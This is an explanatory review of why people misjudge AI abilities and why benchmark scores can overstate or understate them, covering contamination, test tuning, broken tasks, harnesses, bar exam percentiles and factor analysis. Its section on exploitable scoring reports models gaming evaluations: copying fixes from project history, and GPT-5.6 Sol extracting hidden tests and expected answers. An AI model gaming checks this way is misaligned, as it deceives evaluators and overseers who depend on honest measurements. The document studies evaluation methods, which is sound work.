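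To test this, they collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults answered 67% correctly on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. ChatGPT's success rate was about the same on the questions people found easy as on those they found hard. A current model would probably do much better, but the experiment was about people's expectations.

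The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. Their average estimate was about 90% for the easiest questions and 65% for the hardest, which was too high for the easy questions and too low for the hard ones. A separate group of 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the questions got harder. Some of that gap probably reflects a belief that machines are good at math, because among the most optimistic tenth of the people judging humans, estimates fell at nearly the same rate as they did for ChatGPT.

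In the next part, each participant estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard question, saw whether it had solved a different question, and revised the estimate. In the researchers' regression, success on a question that 87% of people failed raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than success on one that 7% failed. Failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified, because how hard people found a question did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it.

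Dreyfuss and Raux mention another possible explanation for the success result. Participants had to predict performance on a hard question, so they may have given more weight to success on another hard question because the two seemed alike. But similarity cannot explain the failure result, since failure on the easy question had the larger effect even though that question was less like the one they had to predict.

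### How far people generalise

Dreyfuss and Raux tested inferences from one math question to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tested whether people also infer many skills from one. They collected 18,972 judgements using 79 tasks from two benchmarks, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For each one, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered another correctly, and could then change the estimate.

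For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. They might expect a model that can answer college physics questions to manage elementary math, but infer nothing about Japanese literature. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which any impressive answer makes people think a system can do everything. To find enough pairs that did change beliefs, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would, and then showed participants more of those.

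An invented example in their paper shows how a reasonable generalisation can go wrong. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. Another can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but not on single-variable calculus. Students learn single-variable calculus first and need it for multivariable calculus, so a user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with arithmetic and both kinds of calculus.

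Suppose there are three subjects with 100 questions each. A user gives the arithmetic model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. The user gives the calculus model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The calculus model is more capable, since it can answer everything the arithmetic model can and more, but its error rate in use is 33% instead of zero. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the user is better off with the arithmetic model.

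Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, using the formula

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the belief that the model will answer correctly, *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this over question pairs and rescaled it so that perfect expectations score 1. With α = 1, the score suits someone who uses a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it. With α = 99, it suits someone who requires 99% confidence, and doubting a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as trusting a right one.

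GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). This is probably because it answered more questions correctly, which made people more confident in it, including on questions it then got wrong.

However, the ranking at 99% is weak evidence. The best score was 0.392, for a much smaller model called Alpaca, and the beliefs compared were BERT's predictions of what people would think. The low scores of all eight models are more informative. When wrong answers are weighted this heavily, a model's score is close to the average doubt that it would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. This suggests people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

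Some of the mismatches would be strange in a person. Meta's Llama-2 correctly tracked football players' positions through several swaps, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It could identify what Hume thought morality was based on, but not which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong.

In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues did not tell participants whether the answers came from people or language models. Participants' predictions were more accurate for the people. This supports the idea that the rule works for humans but misleads observers when they apply it to machines. However, the test used answers from only 15 people and covered only two kinds of question.

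### Expecting a single general ability

For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 online workers in January of that year to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an "AI system". The researchers had chosen language models that were as accurate as the human partners on each topic. Two-thirds of participants then saw the true scores.

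Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner to do so by 0.8. Feedback lowered these expectations, but after all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues also used item response theory to estimate how closely participants thought a partner's abilities on the four topics were related. Even after repeated feedback, participants expected much higher correlations for AI partners than for human ones, although the true patterns were nearly the same. When participants learned that a weak AI partner had done worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates on every topic, including math and video games, where they had been underestimating it.

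Participants did notice some strengths and weaknesses in AI, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single overall ability. But they expected AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's, which Kelly and colleagues call a "general intelligence" bias. This suggests that human projection is only part of the explanation, because people who simply treated AI as another person would expect its abilities to be as uneven as a person's. Trivia scores from 2023 are not enough to establish whether the abilities of AI systems actually rise together.

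*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also found, in controlled simulations, that beliefs formed on one task carried over to others, as if users had one overall impression of the system. It suggests that this is a particular risk with chatbots, because people use the same text box for grammar correction, factual answers and travel planning. Someone who has seen a chatbot write fluently may trust it to plan a trip.

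### Anthropomorphism

People are more likely to apply the rules they use for judging humans to something that seems human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that people anthropomorphise AI systems, or attribute human qualities to them, partly because the systems use natural language and do tasks that people usually do. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that after people watch a machine handle logic and language, they tend to credit it with many other mental faculties.

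The field's vocabulary encourages this inference. Mitchell borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it in 1976 for the practice of naming parts of AI programs after human abilities. "Learning" is one of her examples. People can usually apply what they have learned to new situations, but in 2021 researchers still treated this as an open problem for machines, with its own subfield. A reader who hears that a machine has learned a task may assume it can do this too.

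Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether giving an AI a human appearance affects how people infer broad ability from one result. They put together two sets of math questions. People were right 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to use people for easy questions and the AI for hard ones. Over 60 rounds, 117 participants chose whether a person or the AI should answer each question and saw whether the answer was right. They then chose a final policy for ten questions of each kind.

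Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that someone who assumes AI finds the same tasks hard as people do will end up using it for everything or for nothing. When they see the AI beat people on hard questions, they infer that it has more ability than people and conclude that it must also be better on easy ones.

About half the participants saw an AI that had a name and whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them, with instructions that described what it did in the active voice. The rest saw the AI presented as a "black box". Of the participants who saw the humanlike AI, 34% ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The best policy was found by 55% of the humanlike group and 73% of the black-box group.

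The experiment was small and changed several features at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Most participants found the best policy even with the humanlike AI. Mistakenly using the AI for all 20 final questions would lower scores only slightly, to about 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy. The loss would be larger if the AI were much worse at the easy tasks.

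### Whether experts make the same inference

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, while many AI forecasts come from specialists. No published experiment appears to have tested AI researchers in the same way, so the evidence about them is indirect.

Experience with chatbots does not seem to help people much in predicting what they will do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, sharing and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Experienced users were no more accurate than others. The problems concerned preferences, so the study does not directly replicate the work on ability, and frequent users are not necessarily experts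 on how chatbots work.

Professionals also misjudge AI within their own fields. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, and afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. But these people were experts in consulting or programming, and the developers' mistake was about their own speed, which does not show that they inferred too much breadth from one success.

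*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses the use of language models in place of human participants. It warns that when a model's answers resemble people's on one task, researchers can expect its performance to carry over to related tasks, as a person's would. It also cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared language models' predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

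*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers are prone to the same error and have financial and career incentives to make it. It responds to a widely shared 2023 paper that used a simple statistical method to recover the coordinates of places from language models' internal activity, and reported on that basis that the models had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues fed noisy coordinates, mixed with random data, into a small untrained neural network and recovered a rough world map from its activity with the same kind of method.

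Their demonstration shows that the pattern alone is weak evidence of intelligence. It may not explain the original result, since they supplied the coordinates as numbers, while a language model has to get them from text. They also did not test how researchers reason. The best evidence that experts can make this inference is still historical. Early AI researchers, for example, believed that a machine that mastered chess would have the core of human intellect. Other experts, including Pierce and Bar-Hillel, resisted similar inferences at the time.

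### Underestimates after easy failures

The same rule makes people underrate a system that fails at something easy. If an adult could not count the letters in "strawberry", we would doubt that they could pass a business exam. ChatGPT's miscounting gave much less reason to doubt its exam result, but many people found the mistake more memorable than the result.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding more reasonable than the other. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but it is a more understandable mistake.

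About 450 current or expectant parents saw the reasonable mistakes, and a similar number saw the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who had seen reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the others. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) went on to use it, so the evidence about actual use is weak. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who rejected it because of an unreasonable mistake may have missed good advice.

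Failures may also change people's minds more often than successes do. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, BERT predicted that people would revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Dreyfuss and Raux's theory implies that the same person can first underestimate a technology and later overestimate it. As a technology improves, people who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for the technology adopt it later than they should, because they give too much weight to its failures on easy tasks. Once they adopt it, they use it too widely, including for tasks that people still do better. A forecaster who reasons this way could dismiss a system for years because of its silly errors, then expect too much of it after it passes a hard exam.

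## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's skill. Passing a coding test is weak evidence that a model can code if it can pass by remembering the answers. Some tests also reject correct programs, in which case failing is weak evidence that the model can't code.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric for scoring the task. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly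 matches the key.

A benchmark's task never perfectly matches the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K's problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly loses points. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school math, but they are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

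One way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Scores on two tests of the same ability should agree more closely than scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The accuracy score from BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks. AI companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model, so an apparent reduction in bias may be an improvement in reasoning. The labels on capability benchmarks were not much more informative, since "reasoning" benchmarks often agreed as closely with "knowledge" benchmarks as with one another.

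Most benchmark designers do little checking of this kind. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles that only argued that their design was realistic. However, a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never defended its validity.

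The lack of statistics matters most when two scores are close. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. Another model that scores 82% may be no better. The margin of error covers only chance in which questions the designers chose, not the faults described below, which can shift a score by far more.

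### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, raises scores because the model can recall an answer it would otherwise have to work out.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers screened its 500 problems. Each problem comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model has not seen. Since the projects are public, the human fixes are easy to find online, and AI developers often train models on the same projects.

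OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word.

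The few recited answers are good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, rather than better software development, may be true, but these answers aren't enough to establish it. A model may also have seen an answer that it can't recite, and a partial memory of it can still help.

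Researchers can estimate the size of the effect by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores on the old and new sets. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K. Bean and colleagues report that models' scores dropped significantly on new questions similar to GSM8K's, and they consider contamination the likely cause. The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which researchers can check by giving both sets to people.

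### Tuning to the test

Later work on GSM8K found another reason for high scores, one that does not require a model to have seen a single test question. Developers can train a model on the same kind of task as the test, or choose training data according to how well it improves benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effect in 56 models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted the formula

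accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, α is how fast they rise after that, and *r* is the score from guessing at random. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

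Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra practice, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from chance. When the researchers gave the same practice to copies of the older models, the copies outscored the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Practice alone can therefore produce leads of this size, so they don't show that developers had found much better ways to train models.

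The question format accounted for part of the difference. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the standard method is to check which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability of following the question. Scored this way, newer models were no better than older ones. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. Memorising the answers should have helped in both formats, so it's more likely that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests.

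Tuning raises a score, but whether the higher score is misleading depends on the claim. A model that has practised math problems is probably better at math problems, but it has not necessarily become better at reasoning in general, although readers often interpret a rise on GSM8K that way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this tuning acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating. It is also commercially attractive. Raising scores is expensive, but developers have "a much clearer playbook" for it than for creating meaningful benchmarks, as Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. The models in the Dominguez-Olmedo study are now old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the size of the effect in today's models is uncertain.

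### Faulty questions

Errors in a benchmark can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified because progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The researchers wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the problems.

At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, rejected any correct fix that did not include a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were not part of the stated problem. In one of these, the tests covered three bugs that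 a programmer had fixed at once, although the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model had failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve fairly and the rest were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models were already at 80.9%, so a forecaster who took the slowdown in scores as a sign that coding ability was levelling off could have been badly wrong.

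The same faults helped expose the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which could only have come from its training. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified while contamination raised them, and nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of each effect.

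OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of this benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

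OpenAI has a stake in the result because its products compete on these benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in one company's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. But an independent audit supports the general finding. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a software developer's check of the full set, found that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests demanded the exact class names the original programmers had used.

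### Exploitable scoring

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, but a model that failed all 200 broken tasks could have scored at most 72.6%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 of them. The agents found only about 30 broken tasks with tests so easy that an incomplete fix could pass. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 others in some other way. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, memorized the original solution or found the answer during the test.

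The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history of changes. Their scores were evidence of skill at searching that history, which the benchmark was not meant to measure.

This behaviour can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes METR's difficulties in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had extracted hidden test information and source code containing the expected answers. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted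 them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

Exploits raise scores but are easier to detect than contamination because they happen during the test. Evaluators can read the record of what a model did, or remove the answers from its environment and run the test again. Both checks take effort that published scores rarely reflect, and METR's three figures show that evaluators who find cheating must still decide how to score it.

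### The harness

Evaluators test a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and manages its memory during the test. A poor harness can hide a model's ability, and a good one can provide help that readers of the score don't know about. The GSM8K paper gave its model a calculator, for instance, and a model tested without one could lose points for bad arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build such help into the benchmark, so that all models are tested in the same way.

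The ARC and HellaSwag results show that just changing how the questions are presented can create or remove a lead. Agents take many actions to complete a task, and their harnesses differ in far more ways than question formats do. ARC Prize got very different scores for the same model on its ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the harness. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often have to revise their conclusions about which method is best when they change the experimental settings.

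Evaluators can detect a harness effect by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of the software at a time. They also have to check that the model used that part. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task intended to test a particular tool, in which the agent worked for 41 turns without using it, so success would have had nothing to do with the tool. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one design's apparent advantage in tests of model speed disappeared when both designs ran on the same underlying software.

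Another approach is to test every model in the same harness, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes comparisons fairer, although a shared harness may suit some models better than others. A shared harness is better for forecasters who want to know which model is stronger, but a harness built for one model may better indicate what people will soon be able to do with it.

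### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) showed how much the choice of group affected GPT-4's percentile.

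The 90th percentile came from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. As Martínez explained in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, most people who sit the February exam failed in July, and people who retake the exam tend to score lower than those taking it for the first time. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile for several other groups:

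| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | not given |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score was 297 in every row. All the groups are valid, but the last is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers, whom most readers of the 90th percentile figure probably had in mind. The estimate for first-time test-takers depends on statistical assumptions, which Martínez describes as conservative. The researchers who produced the original figure reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

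The score may also be too high. Tech Brew (2024) reports that Martínez reproduced GPT-4's result on the multiple-choice questions but doubted the essay results, because the original researchers had not asked trained graders to mark the essays.

Even an accurate percentile would not show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work. The bar exam tests only a small part of that work, because examiners can assume that people who know the law well enough to pass can also do things like keep track of a case for months. Nobody had shown that the same was true of a language model. To find out, researchers would have to compare models' exam scores with the quality of their legal work.

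Examiners also write questions with human weaknesses in mind. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Models can also be sensitive to small changes in wording, so a benchmark for them should ask the same question in several wordings, though there is little reason to do this in an exam for people.

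Newer models would probably do much better than GPT-4 on the bar exam, including the essays. The argument about percentiles would then matter less, but the exam would still differ from a lawyer's job.

### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory required researchers to keep test questions hidden. They instead put the questions on the internet and competed on them for years, and the field still advanced. Hardt's explanation is that a benchmark can score every model wrongly and still rank them correctly.

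His main evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when researchers competed to classify photographs in the ImageNet benchmark. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to its accuracy on other image collections, even similar ones. But models that did better than their rivals on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

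Training from scratch gave every design equal preparation. Language models are trained on different and often secret data, so one may outrank another only because it was trained on more material relevant to the test. Hardt also points out that many language benchmarks combine results from different tasks into a single ranking, which can make the order unstable. Adding a few weak models can change which of the strong ones ranks first.

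In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to restore fair rankings by giving all models the same practice. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without extra training, tau averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs, ignoring ties. After each model had trained on practice questions for that benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

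This strongly supports Hardt's claim that unequal preparation distorts rankings, at least among small models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The method also requires access to the model and a supply of practice questions, and it measures how well a model could perform a task after training rather than how well it performs now. Among the leading commercial systems, rankings can still depend heavily on the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark in its coding index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

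Rankings are most useful for choosing between models. A forecast that AI will replace paralegals depends instead on how well a model does the work, and the top-ranked model may still do it badly. Forecasters also compare new models with old ones, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that differences in preparation produced almost all of the new models' lead.

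## Whether AI abilities rise together across tasks

Even an accurate measurement of one skill gives no information about a model's other skills unless skills tend to go together, as they do in people. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlated positively, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. If they do, a forecaster has some reason to infer many skills from one.

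### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a method for summarising many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities, called factors. In its simplest form there is a single common factor, and each model's score on a benchmark is

score = loading × common factor + specific part

Researchers first standardise the scores so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely the models' scores spread. The common factor is one number per model, which is higher for models that do better across the benchmarks. The loading is one number per benchmark, which is higher if scores on that benchmark follow the common factor closely. The specific part is the rest of the score, including luck and any skill that only that benchmark requires.

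Researchers can't observe the common factor directly, so they infer it from the correlations between benchmark scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such tendency. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Researchers look for the loadings whose products come closest to the real correlations. If no set of loadings comes close, for example because coding tests correlate much more strongly with each other than with writing tests, they add another factor.

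Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. A common one, parallel analysis, keeps only the factors that account for more variance than would be expected in a table of random numbers of the same size. Other rules keep more factors, so two studies can find different numbers of factors even when their data are similar.

Some studies use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but does not separate the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. On human mental tests, the largest component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer.

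### What studies of language models have found

Most studies of language models find one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that Ilić and Gignac's common factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters in a model. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general achievement" to general intelligence, because the results looked like accumulated knowledge and gave little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

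Later studies found factors of a similar size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, although parallel analysis supported up to three factors.

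Other researchers have found more factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu thinks the number depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since an analysis cannot find a factor for an ability that none of the benchmarks requires.

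The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If models' abilities in different categories were largely unrelated, the gap should have been much larger.

This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Each model has one number on the scale, and each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that converts that number into an expected score. Epoch AI explains that the index can compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark is useful for both, because the old model would fail nearly everything on a hard test and the new one would pass nearly everything on an easy test.

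A one-dimensional index rests on the assumption that models differ mainly along one dimension, but it gives every model a score, however uneven the model's abilities are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component in benchmark scores and a much smaller one of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the smaller component were good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal, but weak at vision and apparently at math. Two models with the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can therefore suit different jobs.

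### How release dates can create a common factor

Benchmarks can correlate strongly even if they measure unrelated skills. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks whose results span a long period.

Suppose a model's skill at chemistry and its skill at poetry each depend only on when it came out, plus some independent noise:

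chemistry = release date + noise A

poetry = release date + noise B

Suppose a model's chemistry skill and poetry skill each equal its release date plus independent noise. If release date has a variance of 1 and each noise term has a variance of 0.25, each skill has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The skills share only release date, so their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 1. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, or 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. If we subtract release date from both skills, only the independent noise is left and the correlation is zero. Among models released on the same day, those good at chemistry are no more likely than the others to be good at poetry.

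If developers improved twelve separate skills over the same years, and this alone produced a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of skills, the largest component would account for about 82% of the variance ((1 + 11 × 0.8) ÷ 12), far more than in human tests. A researcher who did not look at the release dates would mistake this for strong evidence of a single general ability.

Model size can have the same effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and argued that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu's summary, this factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests share. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

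Most developers of leading models no longer publish parameter counts, so more recent studies adjust for release date instead. Krakauer did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the largest component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In the chemistry and poetry example, the same adjustment would have removed the correlation.

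Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since 2024, as developers have begun to train models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months and 64% among four later ones. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. Models from a short period also tend to differ less in overall ability, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks even if nothing else has changed.

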